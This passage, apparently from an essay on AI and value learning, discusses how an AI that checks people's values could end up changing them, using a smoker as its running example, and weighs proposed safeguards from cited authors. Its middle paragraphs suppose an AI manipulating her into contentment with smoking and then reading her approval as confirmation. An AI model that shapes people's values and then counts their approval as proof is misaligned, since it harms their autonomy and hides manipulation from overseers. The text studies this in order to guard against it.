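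This is a problem for an AI that checks its work with brain scans. Suppose it suggests that the smoker take up running, and she agrees, though she has no strong opinion about it. A month later, a scan shows that she values running more than before. The AI may conclude that it had correctly guessed her hidden love of running, but it might have found the same result for swimming if it had suggested swimming instead.

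An AI's influence on a person isn't always bad. An AI could help a smoker lose her craving, or it could end her inner conflict about smoking by persuading her that smoking suits her and that she should stop worrying. In both cases she would afterwards be content and approve of the change, and her brain would show less conflict. We therefore couldn't tell from her approval whether the AI had helped or manipulated her.

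Sotala's safeguard of first checking with the smoker's present values does better, since she wants to lose the craving and keep her wish to quit. But giving the present self complete authority would prevent some good changes. A young man who finds the idea of fatherhood dull may be right about himself now and still be glad later that nobody treated his opinion as final. Counting every year of a person's life equally would instead allow some bad changes. If the AI could make the smoker content with smoking for the next twenty years, those years would count for more than the one in which she objected.

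Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. Kanwal and Tran propose that changes should be coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and should leave people better able to direct their own lives. These conditions favour removing the craving over talking her out of quitting, though "manipulation" is one of the words that most need defining.

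The smoker could tell the AI which changes in herself she would welcome before it has had much influence on her. The AI could follow those instructions and ask her again from time to time, preferably after she has talked to people who don't use the same AI. The instructions would eventually go out of date, because she may reasonably want different things at fifty than she did at twenty-five, and someone other than the AI should decide when that has happened.
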